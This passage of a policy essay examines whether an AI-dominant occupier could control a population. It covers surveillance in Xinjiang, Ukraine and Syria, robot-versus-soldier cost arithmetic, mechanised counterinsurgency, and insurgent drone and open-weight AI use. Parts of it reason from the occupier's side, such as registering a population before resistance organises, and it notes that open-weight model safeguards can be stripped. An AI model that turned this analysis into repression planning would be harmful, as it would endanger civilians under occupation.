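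In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, the political scientist Anita Gohdes writes that Russian forces repeatedly carried out "digital annexation", taking control of the internet immediately after taking territory. In Kherson, a southern city that Russia held from March to November 2022, providers had to route their traffic through Russian networks within months, which exposed it to Russian monitoring and censorship. In 2025 Russia restricted calls on foreign messaging apps and promoted a state-backed alternative called Max.

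Resistance continued, but it shifted from open protest to covert action. In March 2022 large crowds protested openly in Kherson, and Russian forces broke them up and arrested organisers. That summer, bombs and shootings killed several officials who worked for the occupation. Residents also passed information to the Ukrainian army, which forced the Russians out of the city with artillery and conventional attacks. In October 2024 a car bomb killed a security official at the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and Ukrainian military intelligence called him a war criminal. During 2025 the partisan group Atesh continued to claim sabotage of railways and military equipment, while the unarmed Yellow Ribbon movement put up Ukrainian symbols. Outsiders can rarely check these claims, and both governments have reasons to distort them.

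None of this has come close to making the occupation unsustainable. The surveillance may be one reason, but several others are at least as plausible. Many of the people most likely to resist had fled. Released prisoners have described torture to UN investigators, though Russia denies that it mistreats detainees as a matter of policy. President Putin said in September 2025 that more than 700,000 Russian troops were at the front, and few occupiers have had so large an army so close to the people they were trying to control.

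The partisans also had the unusual advantage of a functioning state on the other side of the front. It could pay, train and equip them, and a tip to the Ukrainian army could lead to a missile strike within hours. There might be no such state to support resistance against a power with a decisive strategic advantage.

### Targeted killing in Syria

In the Syrian civil war, the government used surveillance after its opponents had taken up arms. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, used software trained on written descriptions of deaths to sort killings by government forces into targeted and untargeted ones, then compared regions and periods with different levels of internet access. Killings were more often targeted where people could get online, and more often indiscriminate where the government had slowed or cut the connection.

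Her explanation is that an open network lets the government read what its opponents write, while closing it makes it harder for them to coordinate but also leaves the government with less intelligence. The government chose when to cut the internet, often as part of an offensive, so shutdowns may have accompanied indiscriminate violence without causing it. The CPH Tech Policy Brief adds that online surveillance mattered less where the government had forces on the ground and could rely on older kinds of intelligence, and was most useful in places the government could not otherwise reach.

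Better-targeted killing did not end the war. Bashar al-Assad's government survived its worst years largely because of Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed ground forces. In late 2024, when both allies had been weakened, an organised rebel army advanced from the north-west and took Damascus in less than two weeks. The regime's soldiers would no longer fight, so its files on its citizens were of little use.

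### Preventing an insurgency and defeating one

Surveillance had its clearest success where opponents had not yet organised, perhaps because they were easier to arrest. It takes little force to arrest a suspect who lives alone and has no weapon, so even a list full of errors is useful to a government that does not mind detaining innocent people. Once the suspect belongs to an armed group that controls a few streets, acting on equally accurate information may take a company of soldiers. The formula in the previous section multiplies information by the effectiveness of force, and an organised group reduces that effectiveness.

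| | Xinjiang | West Bank | Occupied Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed opposition at the start | Small, scattered groups | Experienced factions, many of them weakened | A national army and its partisans |
| Control on the ground | Complete | Weak in some cities | Strong behind the front |
| Later armed activity | No documented attacks since early 2017 | New groups from 2021, then large military operations | Small-scale sabotage and killings |
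| Main rival explanations | Mass detention, closed borders | Collapse of local policing | Flight, torture, a huge army nearby |

The pattern could mislead, because governments did not choose these places at random. Opponents tend to organise where a government is already weak, and that weakness also makes its surveillance less useful. China might have struggled in Jenin, and Israel might have had little trouble with groups of eight people carrying knives.

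An occupier with dominant AI would have reason to register the population in the first months, before new groups could organise. If a movement had stored weapons and trained members before the invasion, the occupier might try to destroy it by force during the conventional war.

Ukraine could provide a much better test if the war ends with Russia still holding territory. Most of the front-line army would presumably leave, while the cameras, passports and control of the internet would stay. Researchers would need counts of security personnel, detentions and partisan attacks over the next five years. If attacks stayed rare despite a small garrison, few detentions and continued Ukrainian support for the resistance, the most likely explanations would be surveillance or a population that had given up. Interviews with people who later left might show which it was.

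## Whether robots could replace occupying soldiers

China and Russia used hundreds of thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers alongside surveillance in Xinjiang and occupied Ukraine. An occupier that wanted to use far fewer people would need machines to do most of this work. Whether it could afford enough machines depends partly on how many people an occupation takes.

### The figure of 20 per 1,000

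Military planners often size an occupying force by its force ratio, the number of security personnel (soldiers and police together) per 1,000 inhabitants. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) explains why population is a better guide than a ratio of ten or twelve soldiers per guerrilla. Most of the force protects people where they live, controls movement and cuts insurgents off from their supporters. That work grows with the number of inhabitants, however few of them are fighting.

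Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, compared forces from several past operations.

| Operation | Security personnel | Inhabitants | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| British Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
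| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

The United States at that time had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people. The force that policed the American zone of Germany after the Second World War had about the same ratio, which was enough because hardly anyone there was fighting.

In his 1995 article, Quinlivan presented the cases as illustrations and did not set a rule that an occupier needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. He wrote that having enough troops was necessary for success but did not guarantee it. In a 2003 article for RAND's magazine, he wrote that successful strategies had required at least 20 per 1,000. The American counterinsurgency manual of 2006 then described that figure as the commonly accepted minimum.

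The figure of 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants had little data behind it. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out that Quinlivan based his conclusions on just 13 cases. McGrath, in *Troop Density*, analysed seven military operations and traced the figure to some questionable assumptions. In *Security Studies* in 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested it against 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but he found no threshold, at 20 or anywhere else, at which success became likely.

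Another statistical estimate puts the chance of success at 50% with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and at 75% with 40. On a smooth curve between those points, 20 per 1,000 would give roughly 55%. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reviewed several such studies and found that they generally agree that more manpower goes with better outcomes. This doesn't prove the extra troops caused the success, because a government that sends a large force may also care more about winning.

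According to an article published by the U.S. Army, a force also needs more troops when the insurgency is more intense, and fewer in total when local personnel make up a larger share of it. Robots from abroad would lack the family ties and local knowledge that presumably make local recruits so useful. An occupier might therefore need more robots than it would estimate from the number of soldiers they replaced.

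### What the soldiers and the machines would cost

In a country of 40 million people, slightly fewer than Iraq has today, 20 personnel per 1,000 residents comes to 800,000. The occupier also needs troops to relieve them. By Quinlivan's arithmetic, soldiers on six-month tours get 12 months between tours if a third of the army is abroad at a time. Keeping 800,000 abroad on that schedule would take an army of 2.4 million, nearly twice the active-duty strength of the US military.

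The cost of each American soldier in Afghanistan held steady at about $1.3 million a year between 2008 and 2013, according to Baron (2013), in *Each U.S. Troop In Afghanistan Now Costs $2.1 Million*. The Pentagon's comptroller gave a lower figure, about $850,000 a year, at a Senate hearing in 2012, CNN (2012) reported. At these rates, 800,000 soldiers would cost $1.04 trillion or $680 billion a year, before adding more than a decade of inflation. American spending on all the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks peaked at $195 billion in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cost of Iraq, Afghanistan, and Other Global War on Terror Operations*.

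A real occupier would pay less than this because it would recruit locally. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time personnel were police and special constables. With the same mix, an occupier of 40 million people would need about 288,000 soldiers of its own. It would pay about $374 billion a year for them at the higher price, plus the wages of local recruits.

The cost of machines is

posts × machines per post × yearly cost of one machine

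Replacing 800,000 soldiers would cost 800,000 × 3 × $50,000 = $120 billion a year if every soldier counts as a post, each post takes three machines and each machine costs $50,000 a year. The number of machines per post and the cost per machine are assumptions, but real prices suggest that $50,000 is reasonable. New York's police rented a wheeled patrol robot for a subway station in 2023 at about $9 an hour, or $79,000 a year for round-the-clock use. The American company Boston Dynamics put its four-legged robot Spot on sale in 2020 for about $75,000, so one that lasted three years would cost $25,000 a year before repairs. The Chinese company Unitree advertised a small humanoid in 2024 for $16,000.

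The machines could be much more expensive without changing the result. A soldier costs $1.3 million a year, so the three machines that replace one are cheaper as long as each costs less than about $433,000 a year. The number of people needed to run the machines matters far more, and the next table includes those people at the same $1.3 million each.

| Machines per support worker | Support workers | Yearly cost with machines |
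|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | $3.2 trillion |
| 10 | 240,000 | $432 billion |
| 100 | 24,000 | $151 billion |

If every machine needed its own operator or mechanic, the robots would cost three times as much as the soldiers. They would become cheaper than soldiers once one person could look after about three and a half of them. The occupier could save more by keeping the staff in its own country, where 240,000 office-based operators at $150,000 each would add only $36 billion. But someone would still have to be in the occupied country to recover broken robots, unless other robots could do it.

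Counting one post for every soldier probably overstates the number of machines needed, because soldiers sleep, eat and go on leave, and many of them cook or keep records for the rest. If a quarter of the 800,000 soldiers were on duty at any moment, machines would have to fill 200,000 posts. With three machines per post (one working, one charging and one under repair), the occupier would need 600,000 machines, costing $30 billion a year.

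All of these calculations depend on the assumption that three machines can do the work of one soldier. If no number of machines could search a house or calm a crowd, an occupier would still need soldiers for those tasks, however cheap the machines were.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use robots on wheels or tracks, mostly because flying drones have made it so dangerous to drive near the front. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The outlet's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* cites a defence ministry figure of more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions for 2026. UNITED24 Media belongs to a Ukrainian government initiative, so it has an interest in making the programme look good, but even half as many missions would be routine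 military work.

Most of these robots deliver ammunition and food or bring back the wounded, but some fight. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian positions near the town of Lyman. The report came from Russian sources, according to Defense Express, in *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, and some of the robots carried grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, writes that Russian drones stopped the robots but that Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

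Robots that steer themselves are a newer development. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes one that travelled almost 20 kilometres on its own along a route troops had already scanned, while a crew watched for mines and Russian drones. In December the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore said that AI had driven its robots along a front-line route for 17 hours, which it called a world first. In November it had called an earlier mission only "maybe" the first (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*).

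An occupier could scan every street in a city it controlled, so the need for a map would be a smaller obstacle there than at the front. Driverless taxis already manage ordinary traffic, and the American company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in them in the spring of 2025. The robots in Ukraine also relied on human crews, and that need would be harder to remove. Crew members who no longer have to steer can watch for danger, but the robots still need them. Under the cost example, an occupier would need each person to look after several machines at once.

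Robots also break and get destroyed. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally is only 3,213 for the whole war, so either one of the counts is wrong or they define a hit differently. Ukraine also says the losses have forced Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. An automated occupier would likewise need people in reserve if it lost machines faster than it could replace them. How fast it lost them would depend on the resistance's own drones.

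### Guarding, patrolling, searching, arresting and governing

Occupying soldiers do several kinds of work, and present machines are much better at some than at others.

Machines are well suited to guarding fixed places. Cameras can watch continuously, and installing them along a pipeline or around a power station costs an occupier much less than keeping sentries there. In 2010, South Korea tested sentry guns on its border with the North that could detect an intruder but left the decision to fire to a soldier. But someone still has to arrive quickly when attackers get through, as the 2023 breach of the fence around Gaza showed.

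Drones can patrol far more ground than people on foot. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. In the early years, they reported that about a quarter of these flights made a patrol car unnecessary, usually because the drone's pilot could see that nothing was wrong, but officers still had to go to the other calls.

Ground robots have done less well. New York's police rented a robot to patrol a subway station, but it could not climb stairs and officers had to accompany it. The department put it into storage after a few months. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, crowds set several of Waymo's driverless taxis on fire, and the company suspended its service in part of the city. A hostile population could do the same to unarmed patrol robots. If the occupier armed them, it would have to decide whether they should shoot people for damaging property.

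Four-legged robots can now search buildings. In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent one into a house in Barnstable where a man had fired at officers. Its operator steered it through the upper floors, then found him in the basement with a rifle. He knocked the robot over and shot it three times, but it had shown the police where he was. They used tear gas and then arrested him themselves. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using such robots by late 2025. An occupier's soldiers might search hundreds of houses in a night, most of them with frightened families inside, and would have to look under mattresses and behind walls. No robot can yet do that nearly as fast as a soldier.

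Arrests are harder still. No police force has a robot that can safely overpower, handcuff and take away an unwilling adult. A machine that kills is easier to build. After a standoff in 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a man who had shot dead five officers. An occupier with many armed robots and few soldiers might end up killing people whom earlier armies would have arrested, and so lose any information they could have given. It could also surround a house with robots and wait for the suspect to come out, but this would work better against one frightened man than against a defended neighbourhood.

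Much of governing, by contrast, is reading, writing and talking. Officials register residents, answer questions, check applications and settle small disputes. Current AI models could do most of this in an office or on a phone, so an occupier might automate its clerks before its arrest squads. China has also begun to put robots into official roles. In November 2025 the company UBTech announced a contract worth about $37 million to supply humanoid robots for border crossings with Vietnam, where they would guide travellers, among other tasks. The occupier would still need people to set the rules and to negotiate with local leaders, who may refuse to deal with a machine.

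If machines took over everything except searches, arrests and negotiation, and those tasks required a tenth of the original force, an occupier of 40 million people would keep 80,000 personnel in the country. That is 2 per 1,000 residents, about the ratio of police to residents in the United States. At $1.3 million each, they would cost $104 billion a year, nearly as much as the 2.4 million machines. Far fewer families at home would have a relative in danger, although the 80,000 would be doing some of the most dangerous work.

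"Unmanned" drones can also require many people. The US Air Force once estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people. Many of them maintained the aircraft or analyzed its video, and AI could now do much of that analysis. Small electric drones need far less maintenance, but someone has to change their batteries and propellers.

The supply of robots is another limit, at least for humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. At that rate, making 2.4 million would take more than 180 years. But production is growing quickly, and Ukraine alone makes millions of small attack drones a year. An AI-dominant occupier with automated factories could therefore probably build enough machines, though it is less clear whether they could do the work.

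### The record of mechanised armies

The history of counterinsurgency gives a strong reason to doubt that machines can replace soldiers. Armies have been replacing men with machines since the First World War, and over the same period they have become much worse at defeating guerrillas. Lyall and Wilson collected data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81% of those before the First World War and 40% after it. Other governments' win rate fell from 80% to 33%.

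In their explanation, armies until the First World War got most of their supplies from the people around them, by buying, requisitioning or looting, so soldiers had to deal with the population constantly. Soldiers were often brutal, but they learned who held power in a village, which families were enemies and who might change sides. Most were also infantry, so they could be present in many places.

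Motor vehicles changed this. A mechanised army runs on fuel and spare parts that it can't get locally, so it brings in its own supplies and lives on large bases. Soldiers who might have walked the streets work as crews and mechanics instead, and the rest pass through in vehicles. Lyall and Wilson call the resulting lack of local knowledge "information starvation", and blame it for the misdirected punishments that drive innocent people towards the insurgents.

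To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each country's army by its armoured vehicles and sorted the results into four equal groups. The least mechanised armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanised group reduced the estimated probability of a government victory by about 50%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 7% to 89%. The pattern also held when they compared wars within the same decade. Since 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters had won 4 of 32 wars, while those without them had won 41 of 103.

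Governments may have bought helicopters for wars that were already going badly. Another weakness is that the vehicle count covers a country's whole army in the year before the war, not the force it sent. After 1918, nationalism also spread, colonies began to expect independence and insurgents found foreign sponsors. Lyall and Wilson allowed for some of these influences, but nobody can observe how the same wars would have gone without mechanized armies.

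"Rage Against the Machines", a paper by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, compares two American divisions that served in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most mechanised in the army, with about ten soldiers for each armoured vehicle. The 101st Airborne Division had almost 68 soldiers for each vehicle, and its vehicles were mostly unarmoured. It ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot. The task force built around the 4th had 35,000 soldiers but averaged only 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. A soldier of the 101st said it was "impossible to conduct 'eye/hand' contact at 20-30 miles an hour." Weekly tips to the 101st rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 in January 2004, while few of the 4th's raids caught anyone the division was looking for.

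The comparison can't isolate the effect of the vehicles because the divisions' circumstances differed in other ways. The 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, while the 101st's had many friendly Kurds. Wilson had been a chief of plans in Iraq, and the interviews covered only 25 soldiers and marines. Lyall and Wilson themselves call this evidence suggestive. In November 2004, months after a smaller force had replaced the 101st in Mosul, insurgents overran many of the city's police stations, so the division's good relations had not produced lasting control.

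### What later studies found

Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, found that mechanised units in Iraq caused significantly fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They combined monthly records of violence in each district from 2004 to 2008 with data on which American and British battalions were there. One might have expected the opposite, since mechanised troops may know less about the people around them and so kill more civilians by mistake.

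Van Wie and Walden's explanation is that armour gives soldiers time. A foot patrol under fire has to shoot back at once to survive, often before it knows where the shots came from. The crew of an armoured vehicle can wait while its commander checks the target, and its gunner has a more accurate weapon. The argument should apply even more strongly to a robot, which has no life to protect and could hold its fire when the target was uncertain, even if that meant being destroyed. But Van Wie and Walden expect restraint only from units that respect the laws of war. A commander who cared little about civilians could order a robot to fire as soon as it detected movement.

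Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, tracked how deliberate killings of civilians changed within armed conflicts between 1989 and 2016 as the government's army gained or lost armoured vehicles. Mechanisation had no clear connection with how many civilians governments killed, but rebels killed more civilians when they faced a more mechanised army. Mehrl interprets this to mean that such an army weakens the rebels, who can then no longer count on voluntary help and turn to coercion. Robots that made an occupier stronger might have the same effect. Civilians could then have good reason to hate the insurgents but be too frightened to inform on them.

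Van Wie reports that a second study with Walden concluded that an army's vehicles matter less than how it uses them. In 2006 an American armoured brigade arrived in Ramadi, the capital of Anbar province, where insurgents controlled most of the city and made close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used tanks to drive them out. It then sent more patrols out on foot and set up 12 outposts among the population, and violence fell steadily over nine months. Anbar's leaders decided to share information with the Americans during the same months, so the outposts may explain only part of the decline.

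Ramadi suggests that a partly automated occupier could use machines to fight while the insurgents were strong, then switch to people once the main problem was finding those who remained. This would save lives in the first phase, but it would not save much manpower, because an occupation usually spends far longer holding a city than clearing it.

### Whether talking machines would restore contact

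Lyall and Wilson wrote in 2009 that no technology could substitute for the local knowledge soldiers gain on foot. They had in mind tanks and trucks, which carry soldiers past people without giving them a chance to talk. A robot or drone with a current AI model could stop and talk to people. In November 2025 Meta released software that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, with fewer than one character in ten wrong for 78% of them. That error rate could still garble a name or an address, but most American soldiers in Iraq understood no Arabic.

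There is some evidence that language matters. Lyall and Wilson found that in wars since 1945, governments did slightly worse where the inhabitants spoke more languages. An occupier whose machines spoke all of them would not have that disadvantage or depend on interpreters, whom insurgents have often threatened or killed.

Autonomous machines would also avoid two problems that the American divisions in Iraq had. The machines have no crews, so adding more of them does not take soldiers off the streets. They also never finish a tour of duty. Officers of the 101st noticed that Iraqis gave them less information towards the end of the division's deployment, because people did not yet trust the division that would replace it. A machine could keep a record of every conversation in a district for ten years and pass it on to the machine that replaced it.

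A robot's memory could just as easily discourage people from talking. A villager who quietly gives a sergeant a name can hope that the sergeant will be discreet, but everyone would assume that a robot had recorded their words and face. If the resistance got hold of the recordings, it would have a list of informers, so the villager might prefer to be vague.

Soldiers and marines told Lyall and Wilson that people spoke more freely to troops who shared their risks, and a robot takes no risk. But the villagers may have talked because soldiers who lived nearby could protect them afterward. Machines that stayed in the street all night might do this better than a patrol that returned to base at dusk. Nobody has tested either explanation with robots. If shared risk is the reason, people would tell the machines little even where they felt safe, whereas if protection is the reason, tips should increase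 wherever the machines kept the insurgents away.

The older armies also needed the villagers' grain and animals, so even a harsh commander had a reason to find out who could supply them and what the suppliers wanted in return. An occupier using robots would lack that reason, even if the robots could converse, because they need batteries and spare parts from abroad. The occupier could deliberately create a similar exchange, for instance by letting its machines pay for information or arrange repairs to a well, much as American commanders did with small projects in Iraq.

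The Iraqi tip lines let people call without being seen with a soldier, which suggests that contact does not always have to be face to face. An AI could answer such calls in the caller's own dialect without needing a robot. It could ask better questions than a tired operator and check the answers against other reports within seconds. The caller would still have to want to help the occupier, or at least want the insurgents gone, and believe that nobody would find out.

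## Whether the resistance would have AI and drones too

An occupier that patrolled with robots would mostly lose robots, but it might lose a great many if the resistance had good drones and software of its own. Armed groups outside regular armies have taken up drones quickly. ACLED, which records armed conflict around the world, knew of ten groups that used them in 2020. By 2025 it had counted 469 that had used one in the previous five years, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* The comparison exaggerates the growth, because the second figure covers five years and the first only one.

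### How weak groups catch up

T.X. Hammes, one of the specialists who expect autonomous weapons to favour the weak, concludes in a piece for the Hoover Institution that insurgents mostly use technology already common in their own society. In the 1980s he worked with ten insurgent groups that the United States encouraged to use the latest technology. All ten refused because they did not trust it with their lives. Commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s, but insurgents did not use them for surveillance until 2014 or for attacks until 2016, when hobbyists everywhere had them. If he is right, AI should reach insurgents sooner than drones did, because anyone with a phone can already use a capable model.

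Defense One's *What Insurgency Will Look Like in 2030* argued in 2019 that embargoes would work badly against such technology, because people can build much of it on site and smarter machines take less training to use. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) found that in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, the delay between one armed group adopting a drone capability and the next group adopting it has shrunk to as little as two months. *On the Horizon*, a 2025 analysis, predicts that the war in Ukraine will keep making it easier for groups to get faster, longer-range drones.

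AI and drones may also change how insurgents treat civilians. According to an analysis for Brookings, armed groups will need far fewer fighters, lookouts and tax collectors as they automate. They would then lose some of the support that jobs bring and rely more on coercion. In Berman and colleagues' model, insurgents hold back from harming civilians because angry civilians inform on them. A small group with many drones might hold back less, and the occupier could get more tips as a result.

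### How far behind open-weight models are

A resistance would probably get its AI from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, alter and run them. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best of these on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best publicly available closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only released models and notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private ones.

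The open models trail by more in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier that year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It also points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and that users can strip out its safeguards. People could keep any models they had downloaded before an invasion.

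Running the best model is harder than downloading it. Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1,500 gigabytes of memory, which would take about 47 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. At full load the cards would draw about 27 kilowatts, as much as a couple of dozen homes. An occupier that ran the power grid and inspected imports might notice the power use or the card shipments. Epoch AI found that a single such card, which cost less than $2,500 in 2025, could run smaller models that matched the benchmark scores of the best models from six to twelve months earlier, though the smaller models might compare less well on other tasks.

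These delays are short because several companies with huge data centres compete and some choose to publish their models. An AI-dominant occupier would by definition have no competitor close behind. It could keep its best models to itself and press other governments to stop publication. The resistance would then be stuck with old models while the occupier's improved. In May 2026 Epoch AI equated an average delay of four months with 8 points on its index of AI capabilities, or 2 points a month. If the occupier kept up that pace for three years and nobody published anything better, the gap would grow from 8 points to 80.

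An old model would still be good enough to help the resistance translate leaflets, treat wounds or keep accounts, because these tasks get no harder when the occupier's AI improves. Hiding from the occupier's analysts or breaking into its software does get harder, because the two sides' models compete directly. Even if both sides used the same model, the occupier would have an advantage because it could run many thousands of copies while the resistance ran only a handful.

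### Mosul: a few months of surprise

Islamic State first killed with a drone in October 2016, when explosives hidden inside one killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. That autumn Iraqi forces, with American support, began an offensive to retake Mosul, the group's largest city. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, recalled 24 hours in which 70 drones were in the air and the offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt", Army Times reported.

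In March 2017 an Iraqi commander said that his force had counted 72 Islamic State drone flights on the first day and 52 on the second. He said the number fell to eight and then to none after the Iraqis used jamming equipment (Rudaw, *Iraqi army says it has put ISIS drones out of service*). Jamming may not explain the whole drop, because a battlefield commander has reason to exaggerate and his troops were also capturing the districts the drones flew from. But Islamic State lost Mosul that July, so the drones had at most delayed its defeat.

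### Myanmar: an early lead and a larger imitator

Myanmar is the best evidence of what happens when an army copies its opponents. After the military seized power in February 2021 and shot protesters, hundreds of new armed groups formed, and many joined forces with older ethnic armies. The new groups had few guns and no aircraft, but in December 2021 they began using commercial drones, many designed for farming or photography. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) records more than 2,100 resistance drone strikes in over 600 places by mid-2025.

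The drones had their greatest effect in Operation 1027, an offensive that three ethnic armies began in October 2023. It probably involved more than 20,000 bombs dropped on military positions, according to *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026). By the end of 2024 the resistance held over 40% of the country, and the BBC estimated that the military had stable control of only 21%. The resistance also gained ground because the three armies had decades of experience and used captured artillery against the next base, while the government's soldiers were exhausted and deserting.

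The army paid little attention to cheap drones until mid-2024, when it bought a first batch of 2,000 to 3,000 farming drones from China and set up a drone directorate with Chinese and Russian help. It put jammers in almost all its major bases and seems to have copied some of the resistance's designs. It also asked China to stop the resistance from buying parts, and China tightened its border controls that November. China says it does not intervene in the conflict.

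ACLED reports that a farming drone that cost the resistance about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 by 2025. Higher prices and jamming multiply each other:

drones that reach their target = budget ÷ price × share that get through

In 2023, a group with $300,000 could send 100 drones if none were jammed. At the new price it could buy 48. If jammers stopped half of those, a rate invented for this example, 24 would arrive, and the group would need about four times its old budget to get 100 through. One small group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers.

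During 2025 the army retook several important towns and highways, and its air and drone strikes rose by about 30%, according to ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support*. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* attributed 40 drone strikes to the army and 12 to the new resistance forces in a tally up to 25 February 2026. The army also improvised aircraft. The Guardian (2026) reported that ACLED recorded two incidents involving motorised paragliders in 2024 and 353 in 2025.

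The army recovered partly through jamming and imitation, but it had also conscripted tens of thousands of men, and China had pushed one of the three ethnic armies into a ceasefire. By August 2025 the army had still not retaken most of the towns or the large rural areas it had lost, and Arnold doubts that drones can pacify the countryside. Fighters it drove out of towns went back to guerrilla attacks. Stratsea's *Myanmar's Drone War* notes that one ethnic army brought down a military helicopter with a drone in May 2025.

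The resistance therefore needed its lead in drones most when it was fighting like a regular army, attacking fortified bases and then defending fixed positions. It lost territory when it lost that lead, but it survived. By Mack's argument, it could still have exhausted a foreign occupier. Myanmar's generals are not foreign and have nowhere to withdraw to, so we can't tell from their war whether a foreign occupier would have left.

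### The Sahel: attacks on weak defences

Armed groups in the Sahel use drones, including the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist movement in northern Mali. Lyammouri and Milnes documented 245 drone incidents across seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. The share of attacks by operators with only basic skill fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence creeps on to the African battlefield*, former African service members had guessed that insurgents would eventually send drones in swarms. In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp in Gao. A Russian air-defence system stopped most of the first wave but failed against the second.

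Yet defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 cases. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulations, a mid-priced system of sensors, jammers and interceptors cut expected losses by 48% to 89%, depending on the kind of site, though they expect the groups to adapt. Even so, much of the insurgents' success seems to be due to these states' poor defenses.

Drones also account for only part of the violence. The 245 incidents average about seven a month over a vast area, and Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, prevents worse attacks. Militant attacks killed 3,435 people in the first seven months of 2026, 35% more than in the same months of 2024, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026). These insurgencies were growing before they had armed drones, and their grievances about land, corruption and abuse by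 soldiers are even older.

Together, the three conflicts suggest that a resistance can surprise a state, but that how long its advantage lasts depends heavily on how well the state can respond.

| | First armed use by insurgents | The state's response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | October 2016 | Jamming, by March 2017 | About 5 months |
| Myanmar | December 2021 | Mass purchases and jamming, from mid-2024 | About 2.5 years |
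| Sahel | September 2023 | Little at most sites by July 2026 | Almost 3 years so far |

An AI-dominant occupier would probably respond faster than the American-backed force at Mosul. It could analyse a new kind of attack within hours and update the software on all its machines, perhaps the same week. A response that required new equipment would take longer. AI might then help insurgents in the more remote parts of an occupied country, as Meserole expected it to do mainly in weak states.

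### What Ukraine has that an occupied people lacks

Ukraine has held off a much larger country partly with drones, and has lately added thousands of ground robots, so people who expect cheap technology to save the weak often cite it. But Ukraine is a state that collects taxes, runs an army and has factories that make millions of drones a year, and its allies supply money, weapons and components. Arnold notes that both Ukraine and Russia inherited a large arms industry from the Soviet Union and that foreign support increasingly centers on maintaining the supply of drones.

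Ukrainians behind the Russian lines have the same education and language as those in unoccupied territory, and much the same reasons to resist, but their resistance has stayed small. This is partly because many opponents fled and the Russian army is large, but the contrast also suggests that knowing how to build drones is of limited use to people who cannot safely rent a workshop. An assembly line needs deliveries, electricity, testing grounds and dozens of workers who keep quiet, and any of these could lead the occupier to it.

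An underground movement would also differ from Ukraine's army in its access to networks. Ukraine's army depends heavily on Starlink, an American satellite internet service, and can negotiate for access. An underground movement might have to use phones and power lines that belong to the occupier. AI that runs on the drone reduces the need for a network, and a model stored on a laptop needs no connection. The occupier would find it harder to cut these off than to ban imports of new batteries and chips.

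### Sponsors and sanctuary

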